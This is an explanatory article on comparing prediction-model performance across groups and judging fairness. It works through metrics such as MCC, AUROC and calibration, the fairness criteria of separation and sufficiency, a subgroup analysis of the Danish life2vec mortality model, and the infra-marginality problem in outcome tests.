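# Comparing prediction performance across age, sex and sequence-length groups, and what the differences say about fairness

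## What a subgroup breakdown is and how performance is scored

A subgroup breakdown measures a prediction model's performance separately for different groups of people, such as men and women, age bands, or people with short and long records. Researchers also call this disaggregated evaluation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as common in machine learning for healthcare, where analysts take a difference between groups as evidence of unfairness. The paper also warns that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. Much of the subject is working out when a difference indicates unfairness and when equal performance indicates fairness.

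Some health models read a person's history as a sequence of recorded events, such as diagnoses, hospital stays and changes of job, and predict what will happen to that person next. With these models, researchers can also group people by sequence length, which is the number of recorded events or tokens (the small units into which a record is split) that the model could read about one person. For a Danish model that predicts early death, researchers have broken down performance by age, sex and sequence length.

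### Why one overall figure can hide large differences

An overall figure is usually an average in which large groups count for more. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 90% of 900 people under 70 and 50% of 100 people over 70. Its overall accuracy of 86% is close to its accuracy for the younger group but gives almost no information about its accuracy for the older group, which is no better than a coin toss.

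Drug developers faced the same problem earlier. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports that trials with only male participants led to overdosing in women, and that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required trial results to be broken down by age, race and gender.

Splitting people by one attribute at a time can fail in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues retell the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But it hired only White women as secretaries and only Black men for the factories, so counts by sex and by race each looked acceptable. To catch such cases, an analyst has to look at intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes,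 such as Black women or women aged 60 to 64.

### How analysts make a breakdown

The analyst applies the same trained model to every group, normally with the same decision threshold, which is the predicted risk above which the model flags a person. The analyst doesn't retrain the model for each group, because the aim is to compare one model's performance across groups.

Next the analyst sorts the people in a test set into groups. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, specifies that nobody may appear in both the training data and the test data, and that the test data should represent the population in which clinicians will use the model. The analyst then computes the same measure in each group and puts a confidence interval around each result. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws a new test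 set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and computes the measure again, many times over. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Y is the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), R is the model's risk score and A is the group. For any measure m that is an average over individuals, Pfohl and colleagues express equal performance as E[m(Y, R) | A = a] = E[m(Y, R)] for every group a. This means that the average of m within each group equals its average over everyone.

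The procedure sounds mechanical, but it leaves a good deal to the analyst, who decides where one age band ends and the next begins, which measure to use, and whose record of a person's sex to trust. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021)

Some of these choices influence the results and therefore the conclusions. In a worked example, Mitchell and colleagues tested a smile detector on photographs of celebrities. Annotators had assigned the age and gender groups by appearance, so the figures for "older men" describe people who looked like older men to the annotators.

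### Scoring yes/no predictions

For example, a test set might contain 1,000 people, of whom 100 die during the prediction period. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 10%. The model flags 80 of the 100 people who die and 180 of the 900 who survive.

| | Die | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

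Accuracy is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, (80 + 720) / 1,000 = 0.80. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, 80 / 100 = 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, 180 / 900 = 0.20. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, 80 / 260 = 0.31, so more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

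Accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. A model that predicts survival for all 1,000 people has an accuracy of 0.90, better than the model above, and finds none of the people who die. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) guards against this. It is the correlation between the yes/no predictions and the yes/no outcomes, and it uses all four cells of the table. With TP and FP for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives:

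MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

An MCC of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no association. The model in the table gets 0.41. For the model that predicts survival for everyone, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which analysts count as 0 by convention.

Suppose the same 1,000 people consist of 500 men, of whom 60 die, and 500 women, of whom 40 die. The model flags 56 of the men who die and 24 of the women who die, along with 130 surviving men and 50 surviving women. The totals are the same as before.

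| Measure | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

A performance gap is the difference between two groups in one stated measure. The measure needs stating because different measures can favor different groups. In the table, the model's accuracy is 0.14 higher for women, but its true positive rate is much lower for them because it misses 16 of the 40 women who die and only 4 of the 60 men who die. Some of these measures also change with the base rate, which here is 12% for men and 8% for women.

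The true positive rate for women is calculated from only the 40 who died, out of 500, so its confidence interval is wide. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives intervals of about 0.45 to 0.74 for women and 0.84 to 0.97 for men. These don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

Which measure matters most depends on whom each error harms. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the operators may want few misses while the people being watched may want few false alarms. Their smile detector missed more smiles among men as a whole, and its "smiling" verdicts were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

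### Scoring predicted risks

All the measures so far depend on a threshold. Many models return a risk between 0 and 1, which an analyst can assess directly.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The 1,000 people form 90,000 pairs of one person who dies and one who survives. In 57,600 of these pairs the model flags only the person who dies, and in 3,600 it flags only the survivor. In the other 28,800 both people fall on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show who has the higher score. The AUROC could therefore lie anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96, so researchers have to compute it from the scores themselves.

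Comparing AUROCs between groups can mislead. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, note that the AUROC within a group ignores how its members rank against everyone else. If every woman who dies has a score of 0.3 and every woman who survives has 0.1, while the scores for men are 0.9 and 0.5, the AUROC is 1 for each sex. Yet every woman who dies ranks below every man who survives, so a hospital that worked down a single list would reach her after all the men, possibly too late.

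Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so 20% of the people given a 20% risk should have the outcome. It is separate from how well a model ranks people by risk. Halving every risk score from a well-calibrated model would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the predicted risks too low. A model that gave all 1,000 people a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated overall if 100 of them had the outcome, but it couldn't distinguish those 100 from the rest.

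Collins and colleagues recommend judging calibration from a plot of predicted against observed risk. A single average error can mislead, because overestimates for some people cancel underestimates for others. Errors can also cancel between groups. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of men and women a 20% risk of death, and 26% of the men and 14% of the women die. The model looks well calibrated overall, but it underestimates the risk for men and overestimates it for women.

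### Two fairness criteria: separation and sufficiency

Separation requires that, among people with the same outcome, risk scores have the same distribution in every group. In symbols, R is independent of A given Y. For example, if half of the women who die have scores above 0.3, then half of the men who die must too. The same must hold at every other score, and among survivors. Separation guarantees equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups at any threshold. The model in the example violates it because the true positive rates are 0.93 and 0.60.

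Sufficiency means that the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group, or formally that the outcome Y is independent of the group A given the score R. Under sufficiency, for example, women and men with a score of 20% die at the same rate. Sufficiency is weaker than calibration within each group. If 30% of both the women and the men with that score die, the model understates the risk but still satisfies sufficiency at that score, because the risk is the same for both.

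Separation concerns the scores the model gave to people who later died, whereas sufficiency concerns what happens to people after they receive a given score. A breakdown of true and false positive rates can reveal a failure of separation. To check sufficiency, an analyst has to compare calibration curves because, as Pfohl and colleagues observe, sufficiency cannot be expressed directly as equality of ordinary performance figures. When base rates differ between groups, a model that predicts well for each group will generally satisfy sufficiency and violate separation.

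### Gaps in performance, in predicted risk and in treatment

A model can predict different risks for two groups without performing worse on either. In the example, average predicted risks of 12% for the men and 8% for the women would match their actual death rates. Some fairness methods nonetheless make the groups' score distributions more similar, an aim known as demographic parity.

In 2020, Pfohl and colleagues tested the effect of penalizing models for differences between groups in the distribution of predictions. They trained models with penalties of varying strength across 25 combinations of database, clinical outcome and patient attribute. Some penalties compared whole groups, and others compared only people with the same outcome, as separation requires. Several measures of performance within groups got worse in almost all cases. This is a strong reason to check whether a difference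 in predicted risk reflects a real difference in risk before penalizing it.

Even an accurate model can widen disparities, because how each group is treated depends on what people do with the predictions. A clinic could use a model that performs identically for men and women, then offer follow-up to every flagged man but only half of the flagged women. No performance table would show this difference. Pfohl and colleagues made the general point in 2025 that fairness depends on how a policy that uses a model affects people's outcomes, and is not an inherent property of the model.

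### Who asks for breakdowns

Model cards are the best-known voluntary format. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them as one- to two-page records that accompany a released model and report results for each factor alone and for factors in combination, with confidence intervals where possible. A card also lists unsuitable uses for the model. One of their sample warnings is against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens, which is in effect a minimum sequence length. They concede that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

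TRIPOD+AI is the current reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. The *BMJ* published it in April 2024, and it replaces a checklist from 2015. It has 27 main items. Under item 23a, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)". Other items cover known health inequalities and whether the method of assessing the outcome is consistent across sociodemographic groups. Collins and colleagues present the list as a minimum for reporting, not a test of a study's quality. Their separate checklist for abstracts includes performance estimates but does not mention subgroups, so a paper can follow the guideline and still leave its subgroup breakdown out of the abstract, which is the part most people read.

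The European Union's AI Act will legally require some breakdowns for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page (text consolidated to 27 July 2026), the instructions for use must include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific persons or groups on which its provider intends it to be used. According to the Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation must also give degrees of accuracy for such groups. Neither provision specifies the groups or the measure, but the annex requires providers to describe why their metrics are appropriate.

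These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety law, including medical devices. It also lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, in more circumstances to detect and correct bias. Technical standards could settle some of what the Act leaves open. According to the European Parliament's timeline note *AI Act* (2025), only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

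## A worked case: predicting early death in Denmark by age, sex and sequence length

The Danish model mentioned in the previous section is life2vec, which Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues presented in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (*Nature Computational Science*, 2024). They measured its performance separately by age, sex, birthplace, hospital contact and sequence length, and briefly interpreted most of the results. Some of their interpretations are more convincing than others.

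### How register entries become a sequence

The events come from two national registers. The Labour Market Account has a record for every taxable income a resident receives, such as a salary, a student grant or a pension, with details like job type, industry and municipality. The National Patient Registry records hospital contacts, with a diagnosis, the type of patient and the urgency. Savcisens and colleagues used entries from 1 January 2008 to 31 December 2015.

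Each entry becomes a short "sentence" of tokens. A monthly salary record might have one token for banking, one for the town of Køge, one for an income bracket and one for "manager". There are 100 income tokens, one for each percentile, and 704 diagnosis tokens. A hospital event takes two or three tokens and an income record takes three to seven, with a separator between events. The model also receives the person's age at each event and the number of days between the start of 2008 and the event. An opening sentence gives the person's sex, month and year of birth, and whether they come from Denmark or elsewhere.

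The researchers then put the sentences in date order. The model can process at most 2,560 tokens at once, a limit called its context window. About 1% of people have longer records, and for them the researchers drop the earliest events until the rest fits.

life2vec is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. In a first stage of training it learned to fill in hidden tokens and to recognize sequences with events in the wrong order. The researchers then trained it to predict whether a person would die in the four years from 1 January 2016.

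This second stage included 2,301,993 people between 35 and 65, almost equally divided between men and women. All were alive and living in Denmark at the end of 2015 and had at least 12 income records for that year. There was no minimum for hospital records. The income rule affects the later results on sequence length because it removes the people with the fewest income records before scoring begins.

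### Unknown outcomes and the corrected MCC

Savcisens and colleagues could not tell whether some people had died, because those people emigrated or disappeared from the registers before the end of 2020. They therefore used positive-unlabeled learning, which treats the known deaths as one group and everyone else as an "unlabeled" group that may contain a few unrecorded deaths. Counting all the missing people as survivors would have made some correct predictions of death look like false alarms.

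The ordinary MCC would be biased here, so they used a corrected version from Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*. The idea behind this kind of correction is simple algebra. Suppose a share α of the unlabeled people actually died. The model flags some of those people and some of the survivors, so:

share of unlabeled people flagged = α × true positive rate + (1 − α) × false positive rate

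An analyst who knows the true positive rate from the recorded deaths, and has an estimate of α, can solve for the false positive rate. For example, with an α of 2%, a true positive rate of 0.70 and 13% of the unlabeled group flagged, the false positive rate is (0.13 − 0.014) / 0.98 = 0.118, compared with 0.13 without the correction. The analyst then computes the MCC from the corrected rates.

The calculation assumes that the model flags hidden deaths as often as recorded ones. Savcisens and colleagues describe the unknown outcomes as only "a handful", so the correction is probably small for the whole population. It could matter more in a subgroup breakdown. For example, people born abroad are probably more likely to leave Denmark again, so a value of α that suits everyone else may be wrong for them.

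### The overall result

The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* compares life2vec with simpler models. The second measure in the table below, the area under the lift curve (AUL), is related to the AUROC and also needs no threshold.

| Model | Corrected MCC | AUL |
|---|---|---|
| life2vec | 0.413 | 0.845 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.369 | 0.834 |
| Feed-forward neural network | 0.340 | 0.822 |
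| Logistic regression | 0.149 | 0.735 |
| Life tables (age and sex only) | 0.059 | 0.650 |

The 95% confidence interval for life2vec's MCC is 0.410 to 0.422, so chance does not explain its lead over the recurrent network, an older design that processes events one at a time. The lead is much smaller by AUL, so the two models rank people almost equally well and differ more in whom they place above or below the threshold. Life tables do badly because age and sex alone are weak predictors of death within this limited age range. Most of life2vec's performance must therefore come from the recorded events.

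The supplement does not list true and false positive rates, but they can be estimated from its other scores. A random guess flags half of all people, so its true positive rate is 0.5 and its precision equals the base rate. Its F1 score, 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate), is 0.132, so the base rate is about 7.6%. Life2vec's balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, is 0.788. Combined with the MCC, this gives a true positive rate of about 0.70 and a false positive rate of about 0.12. At these rates, roughly a third of the people the model flagged died.

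A base rate of 7.6% is surprisingly high. It amounts to nearly 2% a year, about twice the annual death rate of the whole Danish population, including the elderly. The supplement calls the test sample "semi-random", and the most likely explanation is that the researchers included extra people who died to get more stable estimates. If so, the MCC of 0.41 is probably higher than the model would get on an ordinary sample of Danes, because the MCC depends on the base rate.

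### The groups and the published readings

The breakdown is in a model card in the supplement. The researchers took 100,000 people from the test set and computed the corrected MCC for each group, with bootstrap confidence intervals. In every group they counted a predicted risk above 0.5 as a prediction of death. They also charted each group's size, its known deaths and its median predicted risk.

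| Split | Groups | Published reading |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35–39, 40–44, 45–49, 50–54, 55–59, 60–64 | Worse for older people |
| Sex | Men, women | Similar |
| Birthplace | Denmark, elsewhere | Large difference, possibly due to unequal group sizes |
| Sequence length | 48–920, 921–1,175 and 1,176–2,560 tokens | No apparent effect |
| Sex by health events | Men and women with 0, 1–4, 5–10, 11–18 or more than 18 events | Contact with health care affects performance |
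| Sex by age | Men and women in each age band | Better for younger people and for women |

The article shows the group results only in charts without printed values, so readers have to estimate the numbers from the axes or get them from the accompanying source data.

### Age

If the true and false positive rates stay the same, the MCC normally goes up as a rare outcome becomes more common. Older people die more often, so equal rates should have given them a higher MCC. Their MCC was lower, so at least one of the two rates must have been worse for them.

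That could mean the model is worse at predicting which older people will die. It could also be an effect of the threshold. The model card states that the researchers trained life2vec on roughly equal numbers of people who died and people who did not, although deaths are rare in the population. After such training, a score of 0.5 means that a person's record is about as typical of people who die as of people who survive, which would put their real risk near the population average, not at 50%. Many people in their early sixties are above that average, so a threshold of 0.5 may flag a large number of people who survive.

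A made-up example shows how much the threshold can change the MCC. In a group of 1,000 people aged 60 to 64, 100 die. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 89 of those who die and 360 of those who survive, for an MCC of 0.30. At a higher threshold, it flags 59 of those who die and 90 of those who survive, and the MCC is 0.41, although the model and its ranking of these people are the same.

The AUL for each age band would help separate the two explanations, but the card gives the AUL only for the whole sample. So the charts are good evidence that life2vec with a threshold of 0.5 works less well for older people, but weaker evidence that their deaths are harder for it to predict.

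### Sex

According to the model card, performance is similar for men and women, but in the main article Savcisens and colleagues write that the model does better on women. The two statements may be based on different charts, since the card has one for sex alone while the article's main figure shows sex only within age bands. If the model does slightly better on women than on men of the same age, that difference could shrink when the ages are combined, partly because more men die, which tends to raise men's MCC.

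Even with similar MCCs, the model could be making quite different errors for men and women, as in the example in the previous section. The life2vec charts show the true positive rate by year of death (it falls the further the death is from the start of 2016) but not by sex, so they cannot show whether the model satisfies separation between men and women. The card has no calibration curves, so it does not show whether the model satisfies sufficiency either.

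### Birthplace

The only difference described as large in the model card is between people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere. The suggested cause, "imbalanced representation of groups", is plausible. A model trained on few immigrants has less data for learning which events matter for them, and their careers and illnesses may differ from those of people born in Denmark.

But there are other possible explanations, and the researchers did not test which was right. For people who moved to Denmark in, say, 2013, the registers contain nothing from before that year, including earlier diagnoses. Immigrants may also die at a different rate from Danish-born people, and more of them may have an unknown outcome. The researchers could have tested the group-size explanation by retraining the model with equal numbers from both groups and checking whether the gap closed. They could have tested the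 missing-history explanation by comparing immigrants and Danish-born people with equally long records.

The category is also broad. It groups a Swede who has worked in Copenhagen for 20 years with a refugee who arrived in 2014. The card mentions that immigrants, expatriates and other residents may have different access to public services, but the researchers could divide people only by birthplace.

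The main article's performance figure, which covers sequence length, health events and sex by age, doesn't show this gap, so a reader who skips the supplement would probably not learn of it. The card lists "None" under fairness constraints, but Savcisens and colleagues do insist that life2vec is a research prototype, and that someone should audit its predictions for fairness before anyone uses it, for example, to inform public policy.

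### Sequence length

The way the researchers grouped people makes it easy to read too much into the finding that sequence length has no apparent effect. The lowest group runs from 48 to 920 tokens, a nearly twentyfold range, while the longest sequence is only 1.3 times the shortest in the middle group and about 2.2 times in the top group. The researchers seem to have chosen the boundaries to make three groups of similar size, which is sensible for getting steady estimates but makes it hard to study short records.

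A person with only the required 12 income records would have about 48 tokens, since each record takes three tokens and a separator. So the lowest group can include someone with a single year of history alongside someone with eight years in a steady job. If life2vec did very badly on people with a single year of history, and there were few of them, the group's score would barely reflect it. People with fewer than 12 income records are not in the data.

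Sequence length depends mostly on income records. The longest hospital event takes four tokens, counting the separator, so 18 of them add at most 72. The longest income record takes eight, so monthly records over eight years add at most 768. Someone with both would still have fewer than 921 tokens and be in the lowest length group, despite having more hospital events than most of the groups in the health-event chart. People normally need extra income records to reach the middle or top group, perhaps from a second job or a benefit on top of a salary, though dozens of hospital events would also be enough.

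Grouping people by sequence length therefore mostly groups them by how many income records they have and how detailed those records are. It provides very little evidence about whether the model needs a long medical history.

That doesn't make the income records mere padding. In a separate experiment, Savcisens and colleagues retrained life2vec on different parts of the data while keeping the people the same. The corrected MCCs were as follows:

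| Data used | Corrected MCC |
|---|---|
| All employment and hospital data | 0.413 |
| Hospital data and reduced employment data | 0.375 |
| All employment data, no hospital data | 0.319 |
| Reduced employment data, no hospital data | 0.278 |

The reduced versions leave out industry, sector, job and labour force status. Without hospital data, the model still reached about three-quarters of its full score. Adding detail to the employment data helped whether or not the model had hospital data. But this experiment changed what each record contained, not how many years of records a person had.

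The flat result may be partly real, because the researchers randomly removed up to half of the events from some sequences during training, which would tend to make the model less sensitive to missing events. The claim that a longer sequence brings little benefit seems reasonable for people with a fairly full employment history, but the charts don't show whether it holds for people with only a year or two of records.

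### Contact with health care

Performance did vary with the number of hospital events. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, a 2023 preprint by the same researchers, reports that the model performs better on people with more health events. This is consistent with the similar performance across sequence lengths, since hospital events add so few tokens.

One explanation is that diagnoses carry direct information about the risk of death. Savcisens and colleagues looked at five people who died after the model had placed them in or near a region of very low risk. Two died in accidents, one of brain cancer, one of cervical cancer and one of a heart attack. The researchers expect such deaths to be hard to predict from a sequence of life events. People with no hospital events who die within four years may often die in similar ways, with little warning in the registers.

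Different death rates between the groups complicate the comparison. People who go to hospital often are sicker and die more often, which tends to raise the MCC even if the model is no better at distinguishing those who will die from those who won't. The groups with no hospital events may contain few deaths, which would make their scores less certain. A medical history plausibly helps prediction, but the difference in scores doesn't cleanly measure how much.

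An empty hospital record also doesn't mean good health. The register covers hospitals but not family doctors, and the model card mentions people who avoid health care or seek it only in severe cases. If a health service used life2vec to decide whom to invite for a check-up, people with undiagnosed illnesses would be among those it was most likely to miss.

### Errors in the model card and later work

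The model card describes one figure as a split by age and number of health events, but the figure shows sex and number of health events. The chart it describes would have been useful because it could have shown whether the model still does worse on older people when they have had as many health events as younger people.

The other slip is a misplaced statement that contact with health care affects the quality of predictions. In the preprint, it is in the caption to the chart of sex by health events. In the published card, it appears under "Sequence Length", where a reader could easily take it as a finding about length that contradicts the card's conclusion that length has no apparent effect.

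Independent re-analyses of these results are hard to find. The code is public, but researchers can get the personal data and the trained model only through Statistics Denmark. Sune Lehmann, the senior author, was still presenting the original results in his August 2025 talk *life2vec*.

Because life2vec makes all its predictions from the same date, everyone in an age band was born in the same few years, and its charts can't separate the effect of being older from the effect of belonging to an earlier generation. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports results for a language model that predicts the next event in a person's life and the age at which it happens. The model got both right 35.3% of the time. Its performance varied systematically over the life course but was consistent across people born from the 1930s to the 2000s. The task and data differ too much from life2vec's to compare scores directly,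 but the pattern suggests that a performance gap between age bands can arise from people's stage of life, without any difference between generations.

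## How base rates and the spread of risk change a group's score

A group's base rate and the spread of risk within it both affect its score, whatever the quality of the model. A model can easily tell apart people whose risks of death are 1% and 50%. But if the risks are 20% and 25%, the person with the lower risk will often be the one who dies, even when the model has estimated both risks perfectly. The base rate and the spread of risk can move a score in opposite directions. The spread of risk is also another possible explanation for life2vec's lower MCC among older Danes.

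### The base rate and the MCC

Let π be the base rate, TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, and q the share of the group that the model flags. The four cells of the prediction table, as shares of the group, are:

TP = π × TPR

FN = π × (1 − TPR)

FP = (1 − π) × FPR

TN = (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

In the MCC formula, the top line TP × TN − FP × FN becomes π(1 − π) × [TPR(1 − FPR) − FPR(1 − TPR)], which simplifies to π(1 − π)(TPR − FPR). The four sums under the square root are the shares of people who are flagged (q), have the outcome (π), don't have it (1 − π) and are not flagged (1 − q). Dividing gives:

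MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

The square root compares how much the outcomes vary within the group with how much the flags vary. It is small when the model flags far more people than have the outcome, as it usually does when the outcome is rare. The table below keeps the true positive rate at 0.8 and the false positive rate at 0.2.

| Base rate | Share flagged | Accuracy | Precision | MCC |
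|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The MCC quadruples from the top row to the bottom, although the model detects the same share of deaths and raises false alarms for the same share of survivors. (Above a base rate of 50% the MCC would fall again, but few health outcomes are that common.)

This effect favors older groups, so a lower MCC among them, as with life2vec, needs another cause.

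### How the spread of risk lowers a score

Suppose a model gives everyone's exact risk of death. Among 1,000 young people, 900 have a risk of 1% and 100 have a risk of 20%. Among 1,000 old people, 500 have a risk of 10% and 500 have a risk of 30%. A hospital flags everyone whose risk is above 15%, so it flags the 100 young people at 20% and the 500 old people at 30%.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
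| Deaths | 29 | 200 |
| People flagged | 100 | 500 |
| Flagged people who die | 20 | 150 |
| Flagged people who survive | 80 | 350 |
| True positive rate | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| MCC | 0.34 | 0.25 |

When a group has only two levels of risk, its AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, because a pair of people with the same score counts as half right.

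The old group has the lower MCC, even though its base rate is almost seven times as high, because risk varies less within it. High-risk young people are 20 times as likely to die as low-risk young people, but among old people the ratio is only three. Many old people are above the threshold, and most of them survive. The model's risk estimates are all correct, and nobody could do better with the same information. The model satisfies sufficiency but badly violates separation.

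Differences in base rate can affect the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the AUROC, even though their formulas don't contain π. These measures are unaffected only if the people who die have the same spread of scores in both groups, and the people who survive do too. That is unlikely when the risks are accurate. In the example, survivors had an average risk of 19% in the old group and under 3% in the young group.

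Merging the groups gives an AUROC of 0.81 for all 2,000 people, higher than in either group. The merged figure includes many pairs of an old person who died and a young person who survived, and the model ranks 98% of those correctly. A breakdown by age excludes these easy pairs, so if age is a strong predictor, scores within age bands will tend to be lower than the overall score.

### Infra-marginality

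Economists faced the same problem when they tried to detect discrimination by people. In 1957 Gary Becker proposed what is now called the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in each group. For example, if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), the outcome test has become one of the most popular ways to look for discrimination.

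Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) show how the outcome test can fail in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. In their example, police officers search every driver who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore succeed 75% of the time for White drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. Under the outcome test, this gap would indicate that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, but the officers apply the same standard to everyone.

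The name comes from the margin, the people right at the threshold. Whether officers use a double standard depends on how they treat drivers at the margin, but the success rate is an average over all the drivers they search, including those far above the threshold.

Simoiu and colleagues also constructed two situations with the same search and success rates. In both, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of the other, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first situation, the group searched at the higher rate faces a lower threshold (30% against 35%), so the officers are discriminating against it. In the second, that group faces a higher threshold (30% against 25%), so they are discriminating against the other group. Search and success rates alone therefore can't show which group is being discriminated against. The researchers built a statistical model that estimates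 the thresholds and the spread of risk together, using extra assumptions about how both vary between police departments. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and concluded that the outcome test can give misleading results in practice as well as in theory.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extended the argument to prediction models. They hold that a fair decision rule usually applies one risk threshold to everyone, and that error rates and precision reflect how risk is distributed within each group more than the quality of the decisions. Their main data come from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offences. The model they trained to predict these arrests had almost the same AUROC for both groups (0.76 and 0.75), but at a shared threshold its false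 positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

A high false positive rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has poor information about a group. To show this, Corbett-Davies and Goel made the predictions for Black defendants worse by giving people with low and high risks the same average risk. This left fewer people above the threshold, which lowered the false positive rate. When it matched the rate for White defendants, the AUROC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

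Equalizing error rates can also cause harm. If a 25% risk is the right threshold for detaining a defendant, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates in Broward County is to use 17% for one group and 31% for the other. Some defendants would then go to jail while riskier defendants in the other group went free.

The two age groups above are a medical example. The hospital could bring the false positive rate among the old down to 0.08 by flagging only 94 of the 500 old people with a 30% risk. It would have to choose them by lot, since their scores are identical, and it would identify 28 of the 200 people who die instead of 150. Or it could raise the rate among the young by flagging about 350 young people with a 1% risk. Neither change would help anyone at high risk.

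Simulations in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) support the same conclusion. In one, a constraint meant to equalize the share of flags that are false alarms increased that share in both groups.

### Objections to the argument

The spread of estimated risk within a group depends on the data the model has, so it isn't fixed. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves explain that when the data are uninformative, everyone's estimated risk is close to the group's average. Suppose doctors order fewer tests for older patients. The model would then have less information to distinguish one older patient from another, so the AUROC for that group would fall, even though the predicted risks could still be perfectly calibrated. Infra-marginality would correctly describe this gap, but a hospital could close it by collecting better data.

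The same paper gives an example of deliberate discrimination. A bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants could base its risk estimates only on postal district and ignore income and credit history. If Black and White residents of each district default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, but the bank can still use them to turn down Black applicants who would have repaid. Calibrated scores with a narrow spread of risk therefore don't prove that a lender is treating the groups fairly.

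Moritz Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates is useful because it gives developers an incentive to collect better information about the group with more errors. The experiment with deliberately worsened predictions is a good reply for the false positive rate, which improved as the information got worse, but a weaker one for the AUROC, which fell as it should have. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the AUROC is a reasonable, though imperfect, measure of predictive performance within a group. A low AUROC is therefore a better reason than a high false positive rate to look for missing information.

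The argument also depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate. An arrest is not the same as a crime, and Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of measurement error perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They accept that past discrimination helped produce the difference in base rates, but think it misleading to call a model unfair for detecting that difference accurately.

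A gap between groups still affects people even when it has a good explanation. In the age example, 350 old people and 80 young people get a false alarm. The old may be better off if a flag leads to a free check-up, but they bear most of the harm if it leads to an invasive test. A single threshold is right only if the harms and benefits of a flag are the same for everyone, and they often differ with age because the same procedure can be more dangerous at 85 than at 45.

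Despite these objections, a gap in error rates between groups with different risks is only weak evidence for or against bias. To find out more, an analyst has to look at calibration, data quality and how the predictions are used.

### Precision and the precision-recall curve

Precision depends directly on the base rate. For any group:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × (π / (1 − π))

This makes it possible to check how much of a gap in precision comes from the base rate. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that sorts ambulance patients at a German emergency department by urgency. For the most urgent class, its precision was 0.27 for men and 0.16 for women, a difference they highlight. The model found nearly the same share of these cases in both groups (0.87 for men and 0.85 for women), but 1.8% of the men and only 1.0% of the women belonged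 to that class. The men's figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.042. If women had the same false positive rate, their precision would be 0.17, close to the reported 0.16, so the difference in base rates accounts for nearly the whole gap.

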